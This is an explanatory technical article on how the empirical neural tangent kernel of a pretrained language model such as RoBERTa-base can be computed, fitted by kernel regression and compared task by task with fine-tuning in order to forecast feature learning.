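# Using the neural tangent kernel of a pretrained model to forecast feature learning in fine-tuning

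## What the kernel is and what it could forecast

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is a similarity score for pairs of inputs to a neural network. It compares how training on each input would change the network's parameters. If both inputs would change the same parameters in the same direction, the score is high, and a training step on one also shifts the network's output on the other. Researchers compute the score at a pretrained model's weights and use it to estimate what further training would achieve if the model's output changed linearly with its parameters. On some language tasks this estimate is within a point or two of what real training achieves, and on others it is ten or more points too low. A shortfall might mean that the model has to learn new features to do the task. If so, one could know this before training starts.

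### Two ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. The main evidence on the kernel in language models comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023), which compared the kernel with real fine-tuning on 14 tasks. The model was RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and was pretrained to fill in blanked-out words.

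A sentiment classifier should label the film-review sentence "The plot never gets going" as negative. In standard fine-tuning, the practitioner adds a new classification head, a small matrix that turns the model's summary vector for the sentence into one score per class, and then trains the head and the model together. The head is not pretrained, so a randomly chosen one carries no information about sentiment. To reduce this problem, Malladi and colleagues first trained the head alone, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything.

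In prompt-based fine-tuning, the model fills in the blank in a phrase added to the end of the input, such as "It was ___." Its score for "great" serves as the score for a positive review, and its score for "terrible" as the score for a negative one. Both scores come from the pretrained output layer, so there is no new head to train. With this method and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base correctly classifies 79% of SST-2, a common set of sentences from film reviews.

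The kernel depends on the gradient of the model's output, and the two forms define that output differently, so the same model and reviews yield two different kernels.

### From a gradient step to the kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x with parameters θ, and take the output to be a single number, for instance the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible". The gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the output rises as that parameter increases. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights, the eNTK is the inner product of two such lists:

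K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

For RoBERTa-base, computing K(x, x′) for a single output means multiplying 125 million pairs of numbers and adding the products. A task with C classes has C outputs, so K(x, x′) becomes a C × C matrix.

To see why this quantity governs training, suppose that step t of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example xₜ and a learning rate η. Let χₜ be the output derivative, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on that example. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χₜ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁), and SGD moves the parameters by −η times that. The effect on the output at any other input x follows in three lines:

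```
f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), θₜ − θₜ₋₁⟩
                      = −η χₜ ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)⟩
                      ≈ −η χₜ K(x, xₜ)
```

The first line is a first-order Taylor expansion, the second substitutes the SGD step, and the third replaces the current gradients with the gradients at the pretrained weights. A step on xₜ shifts the output at x in proportion to the kernel between x and xₜ. If the model already performs well on xₜ, χₜ is close to zero and the step barely changes the output, even if the kernel is large.

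Add up all the steps and the total change in the output is a weighted sum of kernel values, Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), over the training examples. One can then skip the training and solve for the weights αᵢ directly. This is kernel regression, and its test accuracy is the kernel fit of the task. It amounts to training the linearized model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around θ₀, in place of the network itself. Fine-tuned accuracy minus the kernel fit, on the same task and data, is the kernel gap. (All of this assumes SGD. The more common optimizer Adam rescales the update of each parameter and calls for a modified kernel.)

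### When the approximation holds

The two approximation signs in the derivation correspond to the two conditions in Malladi and colleagues' definition of kernel behavior. One condition, linearization, is that the change in output matches its first-order expansion. The other, fixed features, is that ∇f(x; θₜ) stays close to ∇f(x; θ₀) throughout training. Training that meets both conditions is in the kernel regime.

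The second condition is harder to meet. With a small enough learning rate, almost any smooth model satisfies linearization at each step, but its gradients may still change a lot over thousands of steps. Malladi and colleagues therefore tested a stricter version of linearization in their experiments, in which a single expansion around the pretrained weights has to cover all of fine-tuning.

Another name for the kernel regime is lazy training, from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They point out that a model and its linearization always follow nearly the same path at the beginning of training, and they reserve "lazy" for the less expected case in which the paths stay together until the end. For squared loss they give a number that indicates when to expect it:

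κ = ‖f₀ − y*‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

Here ‖f₀ − y*‖ is the distance between the model's initial output and the target, ‖D²f‖ is the size of the second derivative with respect to the parameters (how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move), and ‖Df‖ is the size of the gradient. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1, though it can also be lazy when κ is large. Starting near the target makes κ smaller, so the model is more likely to stay in the kernel regime. This is one reason to expect the kernel to work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Chizat and colleagues found that common convolutional image networks trained from scratch did worse when forced to train lazily.

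In feature learning, which happens outside the kernel regime, the gradients change substantially and the kernel changes with them. Feature learning need not give better results. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) trained small image classifiers in both regimes. They found that fully connected networks generally did better in the kernel regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better with feature learning. A model may well change its features on a task that the frozen kernel would have solved equally well.

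### From random weights to pretrained ones

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for networks that start from random Gaussian weights. They proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random draw and stays constant during training. In a network of finite width, the kernel depends on the weights and changes as they change. A pretrained model has finite width and its weights are not drawn at random, so the 2018 result does not cover it.

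The formula is still well defined at any weights, and Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested it on image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, test error was 4.3% with full fine-tuning, 6.7% with kernel regression using the eNTK, and 14.0% with linear regression on the network's last-layer activations. Across four pairs of network and dataset, the eNTK was 1.4 to 6 percentage points behind fine-tuning, and the last layer alone was 4 to 18 points behind. The gradients evidently hold much usable information that the last layer does not. These networks had new, randomly initialized output layers, so the comparison is closer to standard fine-tuning than to prompt-based fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues extended the method to language models and added an infinite-width theorem for prompt-based fine-tuning.

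### Two meanings of "feature"

"Feature" has different meanings in the kernel literature and in interpretability research, and a forecast about features has to distinguish them. Kernel theorists use the word for the gradient ∇f(x; θ), because kernel regression is linear regression with the gradient's entries as inputs. Geiger and colleagues accordingly describe a kernel that evolves in time as one that "learns some features". Features in this sense are more clearly called tangent features. Interpretability researchers use the word for something identifiable inside the network, here called an internal feature, such as a direction in activation space that tracks whether a sentence contains a negation.

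"Feature learning" has no settled definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls it "much debated" and reports agreement only on the minimum requirement that the hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values. Nearly any training that alters a real network's hidden layers would meet this requirement to some degree. It is much weaker than requiring the network to learn a new mechanism that a researcher could identify.

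The two senses of "feature" overlap at the output layer. The gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the vector of last-layer activations, so one block of every tangent feature is also something that interpretability researchers inspect. The remaining blocks combine activations with the weights of other layers, so they can change because a weight grew, even if no new direction appeared anywhere in the network.

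### A model with two inputs

Four parameters are enough to show the effect that a forecast would rely on. Let

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

Each input xᵢ passes through its own hidden unit, with input weight aᵢ and output weight bᵢ. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) calls this a diagonal linear network and uses closely related models to study the transition from the kernel regime to feature learning. Suppose pretraining leaves a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0.1. The model then computes x₁ + 0.01x₂, so the second input barely affects the output.

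The gradient with respect to (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) is (b₁x₁, a₁x₁, b₂x₂, a₂x₂), so the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′ = 2x₁x₁′ + 0.02x₂x₂′

Fine-tuning on the task y = x₂ has to raise the product a₂b₂ from 0.01 to 1. Woodworth and colleagues show that two weights of equal magnitude stay equal in magnitude under gradient descent with very small steps, so a₂ and b₂ both grow to 1. The kernel's weight on x₂ therefore grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. Over the same period, a₁b₁ shrinks towards zero, and so does the kernel's weight on x₁. The tangent features change most in the direction that was weak in the initial kernel.

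The linearized model handles this task badly. To raise the coefficient of x₂ to 1, it has to move a₂ and b₂ to 5.05 each, where the real product a₂b₂ is about 25.5. It also learns slowly. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and a loss of half the mean squared error, the linearized model, whose kernel is frozen, takes about 34 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps) to bring the coefficient to one half. The real model takes 2.3, because every increase in a₂ speeds up the growth of b₂ and vice versa.

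The task y = 1.2x₁ + 0.01x₂, by contrast, requires only a slightly larger first coefficient. The linearized model sets a₁ and b₁ to 1.1. Their actual product is 1.21, close to the target of 1.2, and the kernel's weight on x₁ rises from 2 to about 2.4. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues ranks the two tasks in the expected order, with κ = 0.1 for this one and 0.7 for y = x₂.

In the example, the kernel's weight on x₂ is small but not zero, so kernel regression without regularization can recover y = x₂ exactly from two suitable noise-free examples. The fit is poor only when examples are scarce or noisy, or when a penalty or early stopping limits learning in the directions where the kernel has little weight. Woodworth and colleagues work out a larger case with d inputs, of which only r affect the target. Training from very small initial weights needs on the order of r log d examples, while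 the kernel regime needs on the order of d. The quality of the kernel fit therefore depends on the amount of data, and a good fit does not guarantee that the features will stay fixed.

A weak direction does not always strengthen, either. Suppose the second term of the model is replaced with 0.1·c·x₂, where only c is trainable. The kernel's weight on x₂ is then 0.01 throughout training. Training on y = x₂ raises c from 0.1 to 10, but the gradient entry for c stays at 0.1x₂. Only the entries for a₁ and b₁ change, because a₁b₁ still has to shrink towards zero. The x₂ direction strengthened in the original model because two trainable weights were multiplied together, and the kernel at the starting point contains no information about that.

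In the original model, the second hidden unit computes 0.1x₂ before fine-tuning and x₂ afterwards. An interpretability researcher would probably say that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature, whereas the kernel's weight on that feature has grown a hundredfold.

### The forecasting question

A poor kernel fit at the pretrained weights might indicate that fine-tuning on a task will change the model's features. Malladi and colleagues similarly suspect that when the eNTK cannot solve a task, the prompt suits the task badly and the model therefore has to adapt more during fine-tuning. They also warn that a kernel fit that matches fine-tuning is necessary for kernel behavior but does not establish it.

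A forecast made before fine-tuning can use the kernel fit, which requires only the pretrained model and some labelled examples, but not the kernel gap, which depends on the fine-tuned accuracy. A low fit by itself is ambiguous, because the labels may be noisy or the examples too few for any method, in which case fine-tuning will also do poorly and may change the model little. A forecaster who sees 60% accuracy from the kernel has to guess whether fine-tuning will reach 62% or 90%, and only 90% would be good evidence that the model left the kernel regime.

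That guess combines two claims. The first is that tangent features move on low-fit tasks, which a researcher can check by computing the kernel again after fine-tuning and measuring the relative difference, called the kernel change. The second is that new internal features accompany moved tangent features, which can't be determined from the kernel alone, as the second hidden unit of the toy model illustrates. The second claim matters more in practice. If fine-tuning only reweights what a model already computes, an analysis of the pretrained model's internals should largely carry over to the fine-tuned model, but if it builds new mechanisms, the fine-tuned model needs a new analysis. Simon and colleagues read the recent evidence, including the work of Malladi and colleagues, as a sign that language-model fine-tuning happens in a nearly linearized regime. If that holds for most tasks, a forecast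 would be useful only for the exceptions.

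## Computing the kernel and fitting it to a task

Fitting a kernel to a task requires choosing which output to differentiate, which optimizer to model, how to compute the kernel and how to tune the regression. A mistake in any of these choices can lower accuracy as much as a real need for feature learning would. TREC, one of the 14 tasks used by Malladi and colleagues, is an example of realistic size. The task is to sort questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The 64-shot version has 64 training examples per class.

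### Choosing the output

In prompt-based fine-tuning, the outputs are logits, the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. For TREC, Malladi and colleagues put a blank and a colon in front of the question and read off the logits of six label words: Description, Expression, Entity, Human, Location and Number. Each logit is the inner product of the model's activation vector at the blank and the label word's vector in the pretrained output layer.

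In standard fine-tuning the logits come from a new head, and the kernel depends heavily on how that head is initialized, because the gradient for every lower layer passes through it. If the head starts at zero, the lower-layer gradients are zero and the kernel reduces to the inner product of last-layer activations. If the head is random, the gradients measure how training would move the summary vector along random directions. Malladi and colleagues first train only the head, which is known as linear probing, aiming for a better starting point. Training in the kernel regime ends close to where it started, and they conjecture that the probed head is closer than a random one to the head that fine-tuning finds.

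Linear probing fits the head to the labels, so the kernel depends on them too, and a new training set requires a new head and a new kernel. A prompt-based kernel depends only on the model, the prompt and the inputs, so one can compute it once for a large pool of examples and reuse it.

### Matching the kernel to the optimizer

The inner product of two gradients is the right kernel for SGD but not for Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square, and moves the parameter by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If g hardly changes over the period that the averages cover, then m ≈ g and v ≈ g², so m/√v is approximately g/|g|, the sign of the gradient. Malladi and colleagues model Adam early in training as SignGD, an optimizer that always moves each parameter by η against the sign of its gradient.

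The kernel follows by the same steps as for SGD, with χₜ again the output derivative:

```
θₜ − θₜ₋₁ = −η sign(χₜ ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁))
          = −η sign(χₜ) sign(∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁))

f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), θₜ − θₜ₋₁⟩
                      ≈ −η sign(χₜ) ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), sign(∇f(xₜ; θ₀))⟩
```

The inner product in the last line is the asymmetric SignGD kernel. It pairs the gradient at the test input with the signs of the gradient at the training input, so swapping the inputs changes its value. Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a version that takes the signs on both sides. This version is easier to fit, but it doesn't follow from any optimizer's update.

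The two-input model f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0.1, gives a different result for each kernel:

| Kernel | Formula | In the two-input model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩ | 2x₁x₁′ + 0.02x₂x₂′ |
| Asymmetric SignGD | ⟨∇f(x), sign ∇f(x′)⟩ | 2x₁·sign(x₁′) + 0.2x₂·sign(x₂′) |
| Symmetric SignGD | ⟨sign ∇f(x), sign ∇f(x′)⟩ | 2·sign(x₁x₁′) + 2·sign(x₂x₂′) |

The second input has a hundredth of the first input's weight under SGD, a tenth under the asymmetric sign kernel, and equal weight under the symmetric one. Adam may therefore be able to learn a direction that is too weak for SGD to learn from a few examples, so a forecast for one optimizer may not hold for the other.

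The sign kernel covers only early training because the approximation m/√v ≈ sign(g) fails once gradients start to change. Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between +1 and −1. Its running average is close to 0 and the average of its square is 1, so Adam barely moves the parameter, while SignGD takes a full step every time. Or suppose the gradient drops from 1 to 0.01. For a while v still reflects the old, larger values and Adam's steps are tiny, while SignGD's stay the same size. In both cases the update depends on the history of gradients, which a kernel can't express because it is a function of only two inputs. Malladi and colleagues cite a concurrent theoretical result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

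The derivation also treats only one example and one output at a time. Because the sign of a sum of gradients is not the sum of their signs, the formula doesn't extend exactly to batches the way the SGD formula does. It also drops the size of the output derivative, so an example the model has nearly solved changes the parameters as much as one it gets badly wrong. To compensate, the formal theorem assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to the largest output derivative. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning with SignGD reached accuracy comparable to Adam's, which supports using SignGD as a stand-in for Adam but doesn't establish whether a fixed kernel describes either of them.

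### What the kernel costs

With C classes, Malladi and colleagues treat each logit as a separate output, so N training examples give a CN × CN kernel matrix. This is the most general option because the regression can use relations between logits. For example, if a training step that raises the "Human" logit also tends to raise the "Entity" logit, the off-diagonal entries reflect this.

For 64-shot TREC there are 6 × 64 = 384 training examples with 6 logits each, which gives 2,304 gradients. Each gradient of RoBERTa-base has 125 million entries and takes up 0.5 gigabytes in single precision, so storing all of them would take about 1.15 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single graphics processor. The finished kernel matrix has only 5.3 million entries and takes up about 21 megabytes, so the difficulty lies in computing it from the gradients.

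*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) works out the time and memory that the available methods need. The direct method computes the gradients and multiplies them together. Because the kernel is a sum over layers, one can do this one layer at a time and discard each layer's gradients before starting the next. For a single 768 × 768 weight matrix, the 2,304 gradients fit in about 5.4 gigabytes.

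Another method avoids storing gradients for one of the two inputs. A Jacobian-vector product takes a direction v in parameter space and returns ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ for every logit of x, in a single pass that costs about as much as running the model forward. It never builds ∇f(x). To get a column of the kernel, one computes the gradient of one logit at x′ by ordinary backpropagation and feeds it in as the direction v:

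K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ with v = ∇f(x′)

Malladi and colleagues combined backpropagation and Jacobian-vector products in this way. The same method gives the asymmetric sign kernel if v is set to sign(∇f(x′)). It doesn't work for the symmetric sign kernel, because taking the signs of ∇f(x) requires the full gradient, and computing this kernel took them substantially more memory and time.

According to Novak and colleagues, Jacobian-vector products are faster than multiplying stored gradients when a forward pass takes fewer than C × P multiplications, where P is the number of parameters. For TREC, that threshold is 750 million. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per weight and token, so the two methods take about the same time on a ten-token question. Multiplying stored gradients is faster for longer texts if there is enough memory.

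Novak and colleagues also propose a method called structured derivatives, which exploits the form of the gradients. If a weight matrix receives the activation vector a and the logit has gradient d with respect to the matrix's output, then the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product of d and a. The inner product of two such gradients factors:

⟨d aᵀ, d′ a′ᵀ⟩ = ⟨d, d′⟩ · ⟨a, a′⟩

A 768 × 768 matrix then needs 1,537 multiplications instead of 589,824. A language model applies the same matrix to every token, so one has to sum this product over all pairs of tokens, and the advantage shrinks as texts get longer. On image models with 1,000 classes, Novak and colleagues found that structured derivatives were often the only method that could compute the full kernel.

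Even so, fitting the kernel at this scale doesn't save computation compared with fine-tuning. Filling the training block of the TREC kernel takes 2,304 × 384, or about 880,000, Jacobian-vector products (half as many using the kernel's symmetry). The validation set and the 500 test questions add two million more. A fine-tuning run in the set-up of Malladi and colleagues lasts 12,288 steps with at most 8 examples each, so it processes fewer than 100,000 examples. Their full search over 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate for SGD processes about 860,000. For someone who only wants to know how accurate the fine-tuned model will be, it makes more sense to fine-tune it. The kernel is worth computing when it can be reused many times, or for what it might reveal about how the model reaches that accuracy.

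In *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues reused a kernel in this way to estimate how much each training example contributes to a fine-tuned model's accuracy, which would ordinarily require fine-tuning again on a huge number of subsets. The kernel for a subset is a submatrix of the kernel for the full set, so they computed the full kernel once and solved a small regression for each subset. A forecaster could do the same to see how the kernel fit grows from 8 to 16 to 64 examples per class. This helps in interpreting a low fit, since a fit that is still rising steeply suggests a shortage of examples.

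### Cheaper approximations

The factor of C² in the size of the matrix is the easiest thing to remove. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, add up the logits, divide by √C, and use the gradient of this single number. The resulting pseudo-NTK has one entry per pair of examples:

K̂(x, x′) = (1/C) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x′)

TREC then needs 384 gradients instead of the 2,304 needed for the full kernel. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, memory use falls from 1.8 terabytes to 18 gigabytes. The regression uses the same small kernel for every class, which amounts to training a separate classifier for each class against the rest.

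Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a fully connected network of width n, but only at random initialization. The proof depends on the last layer being random, and in prompt-based fine-tuning the last layer consists of pretrained word vectors. When a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, its prediction depends on the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible", but the pseudo-NTK uses the gradient of their sum. If the vectors for the two words were independent Gaussians, their sum and difference would have the same distribution, so either could be used. Pretrained vectors for two related adjectives may well share a large component, which doubles in the sum but cancels in the difference.

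In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues on image networks, the pseudo-NTK drifted away from the full kernel during training, yet after 50 epochs the two gave nearly the same predictions. The pseudo-NTK also almost always gave higher test accuracy. They have no firm explanation for this, but suggest that its restricted form may act as a kind of regularization. A kernel gap computed with the pseudo-NTK may therefore be smaller than one computed with the full kernel, so a comparison shouldn't mix the two.

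Random projection keeps all the logits but shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with m rows. The kernel is then approximated by inner products of the resulting vectors of length m. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, if every gradient has squared length at most c, a given inner product is off by cε or more with probability at most 4·exp(−(ε² − ε³)m/4). An m of about 9,500 is enough to keep the inner products for all pairs of the 2,304 TREC gradients within 0.1c of their true values with 99% probability. This reduces the storage for the gradients from 1.15 terabytes to 88 megabytes.

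Projection saves memory, but projecting one gradient takes as much arithmetic as 9,500 full inner products, unless the random matrix has a structure that allows faster multiplication. The error bound is relative to the largest squared gradient length, not to the individual kernel entry. In the two-input model, the weak input contributes 1% of what the strong one does, so an error of 10% could hide it. A forecast of feature learning depends on the weak directions, so a forecaster who uses projection should check that the kernel fit barely changes when m doubles.

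### Low-rank fine-tuning and the same lemma

The lemma is also relevant to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method for fine-tuning with fewer trainable parameters. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank r = 8, B and A have 12,288 entries in total, compared with 589,824 in W. A starts with random Gaussian entries and B starts at zero, so the model's output is unchanged at first.

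Malladi and colleagues compare the kernels of full fine-tuning and LoRA for one such layer. With a and d as before, the layer computes Wa + BAa, and the gradients are

```
full fine-tuning:  for W:  d aᵀ                 kernel: ⟨d, d′⟩ ⟨a, a′⟩
LoRA:              for B:  d (Aa)ᵀ              kernel: ⟨d, d′⟩ ⟨Aa, Aa′⟩
                   for A:  Bᵀd aᵀ = 0, as B = 0
```

LoRA's kernel differs from the full fine-tuning kernel only in using a random projection Aa in place of each activation vector a. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, ⟨Aa, Aa′⟩ is close to ⟨a, a′⟩ if the rank r is large enough and A has the right scale, and the two kernels are then nearly the same. In the kernel regime the kernel determines the result of training, so LoRA should reach about the same model as full fine-tuning.

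The theorem guarantees little at the ranks people actually use. It bounds the probability of a large error in any of the N² entries by 4N²·exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4). For r = 8 this expression is greater than 1 for every ε and N, so the bound is uninformative. With 384 examples and ε = 0.5, lowering the bound to 1% would require a rank of about 570, which is most of the layer's width of 768. At r = 8 the random factor ‖Aa‖² for a unit vector a has a standard deviation equal to 50% of its mean.

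The experimental results are better than the bound guarantees. With r = 8 and 64 examples per class, the LoRA kernel's accuracy was within three points of the full kernel's on all six tasks that Malladi and colleagues tried. The errors may partly cancel in the sum over layers because each layer has its own random matrix, and a classifier can also tolerate a good deal of noise in individual kernel entries.

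The argument explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is itself in the kernel regime, as Malladi and colleagues acknowledge. It requires B to stay near zero, which keeps A's gradient near zero too. If B must grow to fit the task, A starts to learn, the projection is no longer random, and the comparison with the full kernel no longer holds. Theory and experiment therefore give some support for extending a forecast of a good fit from full fine-tuning to LoRA. For tasks with a poor fit, the theorem gives no reason to expect the two methods to behave alike.

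### Fitting the regression

With squared loss, kernel regression has a closed-form solution. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels, f₀ the pretrained model's output and λ the strength of regularization. The prediction for a new input x is

f̂(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) [K(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The kernel describes how training changes the output, so the regression fits the difference between the labels and the pretrained output f₀, and the prediction adds this fitted correction to f₀. Mohamadi and colleagues use this formula with λ = 0. Wang and colleagues leave out f₀, which discards what the model could do before fine-tuning. This would lose nothing for a randomly initialized network, but RoBERTa-base is already 79% accurate on film reviews before fine-tuning.

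Adding f₀ creates a problem of scale because labels are usually one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, while logits may be many times larger or differ from each other by much more than 1. Malladi and colleagues therefore multiply the labels by a factor and search over 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and infinity, where infinity means leaving out the pretrained logits.

Regularization keeps the regression from relying on directions in which the kernel has little weight and noise dominates. Malladi and colleagues try five strengths: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For each training set, they pick the best of the resulting 25 combinations on a separate validation set of the same size. They find the weights by gradient descent on a regularized logistic loss instead of using the closed-form solution. But they justify scaling the labels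 in terms of squared distance from a one-hot vector, so anyone reproducing the results should check the published code to see how the loss and the scaling are used together.

The asymmetric kernel needs a different solver. Malladi and colleagues take one from earlier work on asymmetric kernels, which solves for two sets of weights, α and β, at once:

```
[ I/γ   H  ] [α]   [1]
[ Hᵀ   I/γ ] [β] = [1]        with Hᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)
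```

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and γ controls the regularization. The classifier is Σⱼ βⱼyⱼK(x, xⱼ). It uses only β because the SignGD derivation requires the weights on the signs of the training gradients.

### Two reviews by hand

Take a model with a single output, positive for a good review and negative for a bad one, and two training reviews, A with label +1 and B with label −1. Suppose the pretrained model outputs 0.5 on A and 0.1 on B, so it gets A right and B wrong. Suppose also that the kernel is 2 between each review and itself and 1 between A and B. With λ = 0, the weights have to account for the errors 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and −1 − 0.1 = −1.1:

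```
2α_A + α_B =  0.5
α_A + 2α_B = −1.1        →   α_A = 0.7,  α_B = −0.9
```

The weight on B is larger because the model was further off on B. Now take a test review with a pretrained output of −0.2 and kernel values of 1.5 with A and 0.5 with B. The prediction is

−0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.4

The pretrained model called the review bad. The kernel regression calls it good, because its gradient is more like A's.

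The tuning choices can change this answer. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is 3, so the strongest setting in the grid of Malladi and colleagues is λ = 3. Adding λ to the diagonal entries raises them from 2 to 5 and shrinks the weights to 0.15 and −0.25. The prediction becomes −0.2 + 0.225 − 0.125 = −0.1, so the review is again classified as bad.

Without the pretrained output, the weights at λ = 0 would be 1 and −1, and the prediction would be 1.0. Scaling up the labels moves the prediction, divided by the label scale, towards that value. With labels of +10 and −10, the weights are 9.7 and −9.9, and the prediction is 9.4, or 0.94 after dividing by 10. A large label scale therefore makes the pretrained output negligible, which is why a scale of infinity means leaving it out.

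### Faults that look like a poor fit

The clearest warning comes from TREC, where the asymmetric sign kernel reached only about 21% accuracy at 64 shots in prompt-based form, against 82% for the symmetric sign kernel and 78% for the SGD kernel. The pretrained model gets 27% without any training, so the regression made it worse, and the 21% shouldn't be taken as a sign that Adam has to learn new features for this task. Going from 16 to 64 shots raised the symmetric kernel's accuracy from 58% to 82%, but the asymmetric kernel started at 23% and didn't improve. With a new head in place of the prompt, the same asymmetric kernel and solver reached 85%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the non-standard solver can make the asymmetric kernel perform worse. The symmetric kernel's higher accuracy supports this, but the 85% with a new head shows that the solver doesn't fail on every form of TREC.

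This case suggests two checks. If the regression includes the pretrained output, a very strong penalty drives all the fitted weights to zero and returns the pretrained model's accuracy, so a properly tuned fit should not fall far below that level. If it does, the solver or the tuning is probably at fault. A large disagreement between two related kernels on the same data is also suspicious, although the two-input model shows that kernels for different optimizers can legitimately differ.

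To separate errors in the kernel from errors in the regression, one can take one very small SGD step on a single training example and compare the change in output on other examples with −ηχK. For the asymmetric sign kernel, this should be a SignGD step. A mismatch means the kernel is wrong. Possible causes are a layer that was frozen when the kernel was computed but will train during fine-tuning, the wrong label words, or dropout left on, which makes each gradient come from a different random part of the network. If the changes match but the fit is still poor, either the regression is at fault or the task is hard for the kernel.

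Tuning can also produce an apparent shortfall. A 16-shot task with two classes has 32 validation examples, so a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With so little data, the setting that scores best out of 25 will often be mediocre. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since it involves choosing among 15 settings for SGD and checking repeatedly for the best stopping point. Part of any gap between the kernel and fine-tuning on a single training set is therefore due to luck in the selection. Averaging over several training sets reduces this effect, and Malladi and colleagues used five at 16 and 64 shots.

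Finally, the kernel has to match the fine-tuning setup. If an SGD kernel is compared with a model fine-tuned with Adam, the gap between them reflects the difference in optimizer as well as any change in features. Comparing a kernel computed with a prompt to a model fine-tuned with a new head causes the same problem. Anyone using the fit as a forecast should also choose the output, the kernel and the tuning grid before looking at any fine-tuned accuracy, because each choice can create or remove a gap.

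## How well the kernel matches fine-tuning, task by task

Kernel regression scores within 1.5 points of fine-tuning on most single-sentence tasks. It trails by a few points on most tasks that compare two sentences, and by eight to fifteen points on three tasks. These figures come from the 2023 experiments of Malladi and colleagues on RoBERTa-base. For each of 14 tasks, they drew random training sets of 16, 64 or 512 examples per class and ran both methods on each set. They averaged the results over five draws at 16 and 64 examples and three draws at 512. They count a task as solved by the kernel if it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score, but they chose this threshold by hand and urge readers to look at the actual scores.

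### Results with 64 examples per class

The table compares prompt-based fine-tuning with SGD to the matching SGD kernel. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on MRPC and QQP, where they are F1, which combines the share of true paraphrases a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Gap | Kernel as % of fine-tuning |
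|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film review: positive or negative | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 99 |
| SST-5 | Film review: five grades | 45.8 | 46.0 | −0.2 | 100 |
| MR | Film review: positive or negative | 85.6 | 86.4 | −0.8 | 101 |
| CR | Product review: positive or negative | 94.3 | 93.7 | 0.6 | 99 |
| MPQA | Short phrase: positive or negative | 84.8 | 81.2 | 3.6 | 96 |
| Subj | Sentence: subjective or objective | 92.9 | 91.4 | 1.5 | 98 |
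| TREC | Question: six types | 93.2 | 77.8 | 15.4 | 83 |
| AG News | News article: four topics | 86.8 | 85.6 | 1.2 | 99 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 68.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 | 88 |
| SNLI | The same as MNLI | 77.3 | 65.5 | 11.8 | 85 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 | 5.5 | 92 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 68.9 | 66.5 | 2.4 | 97 |
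| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 82.8 | 79.2 | 3.6 | 96 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 96 |

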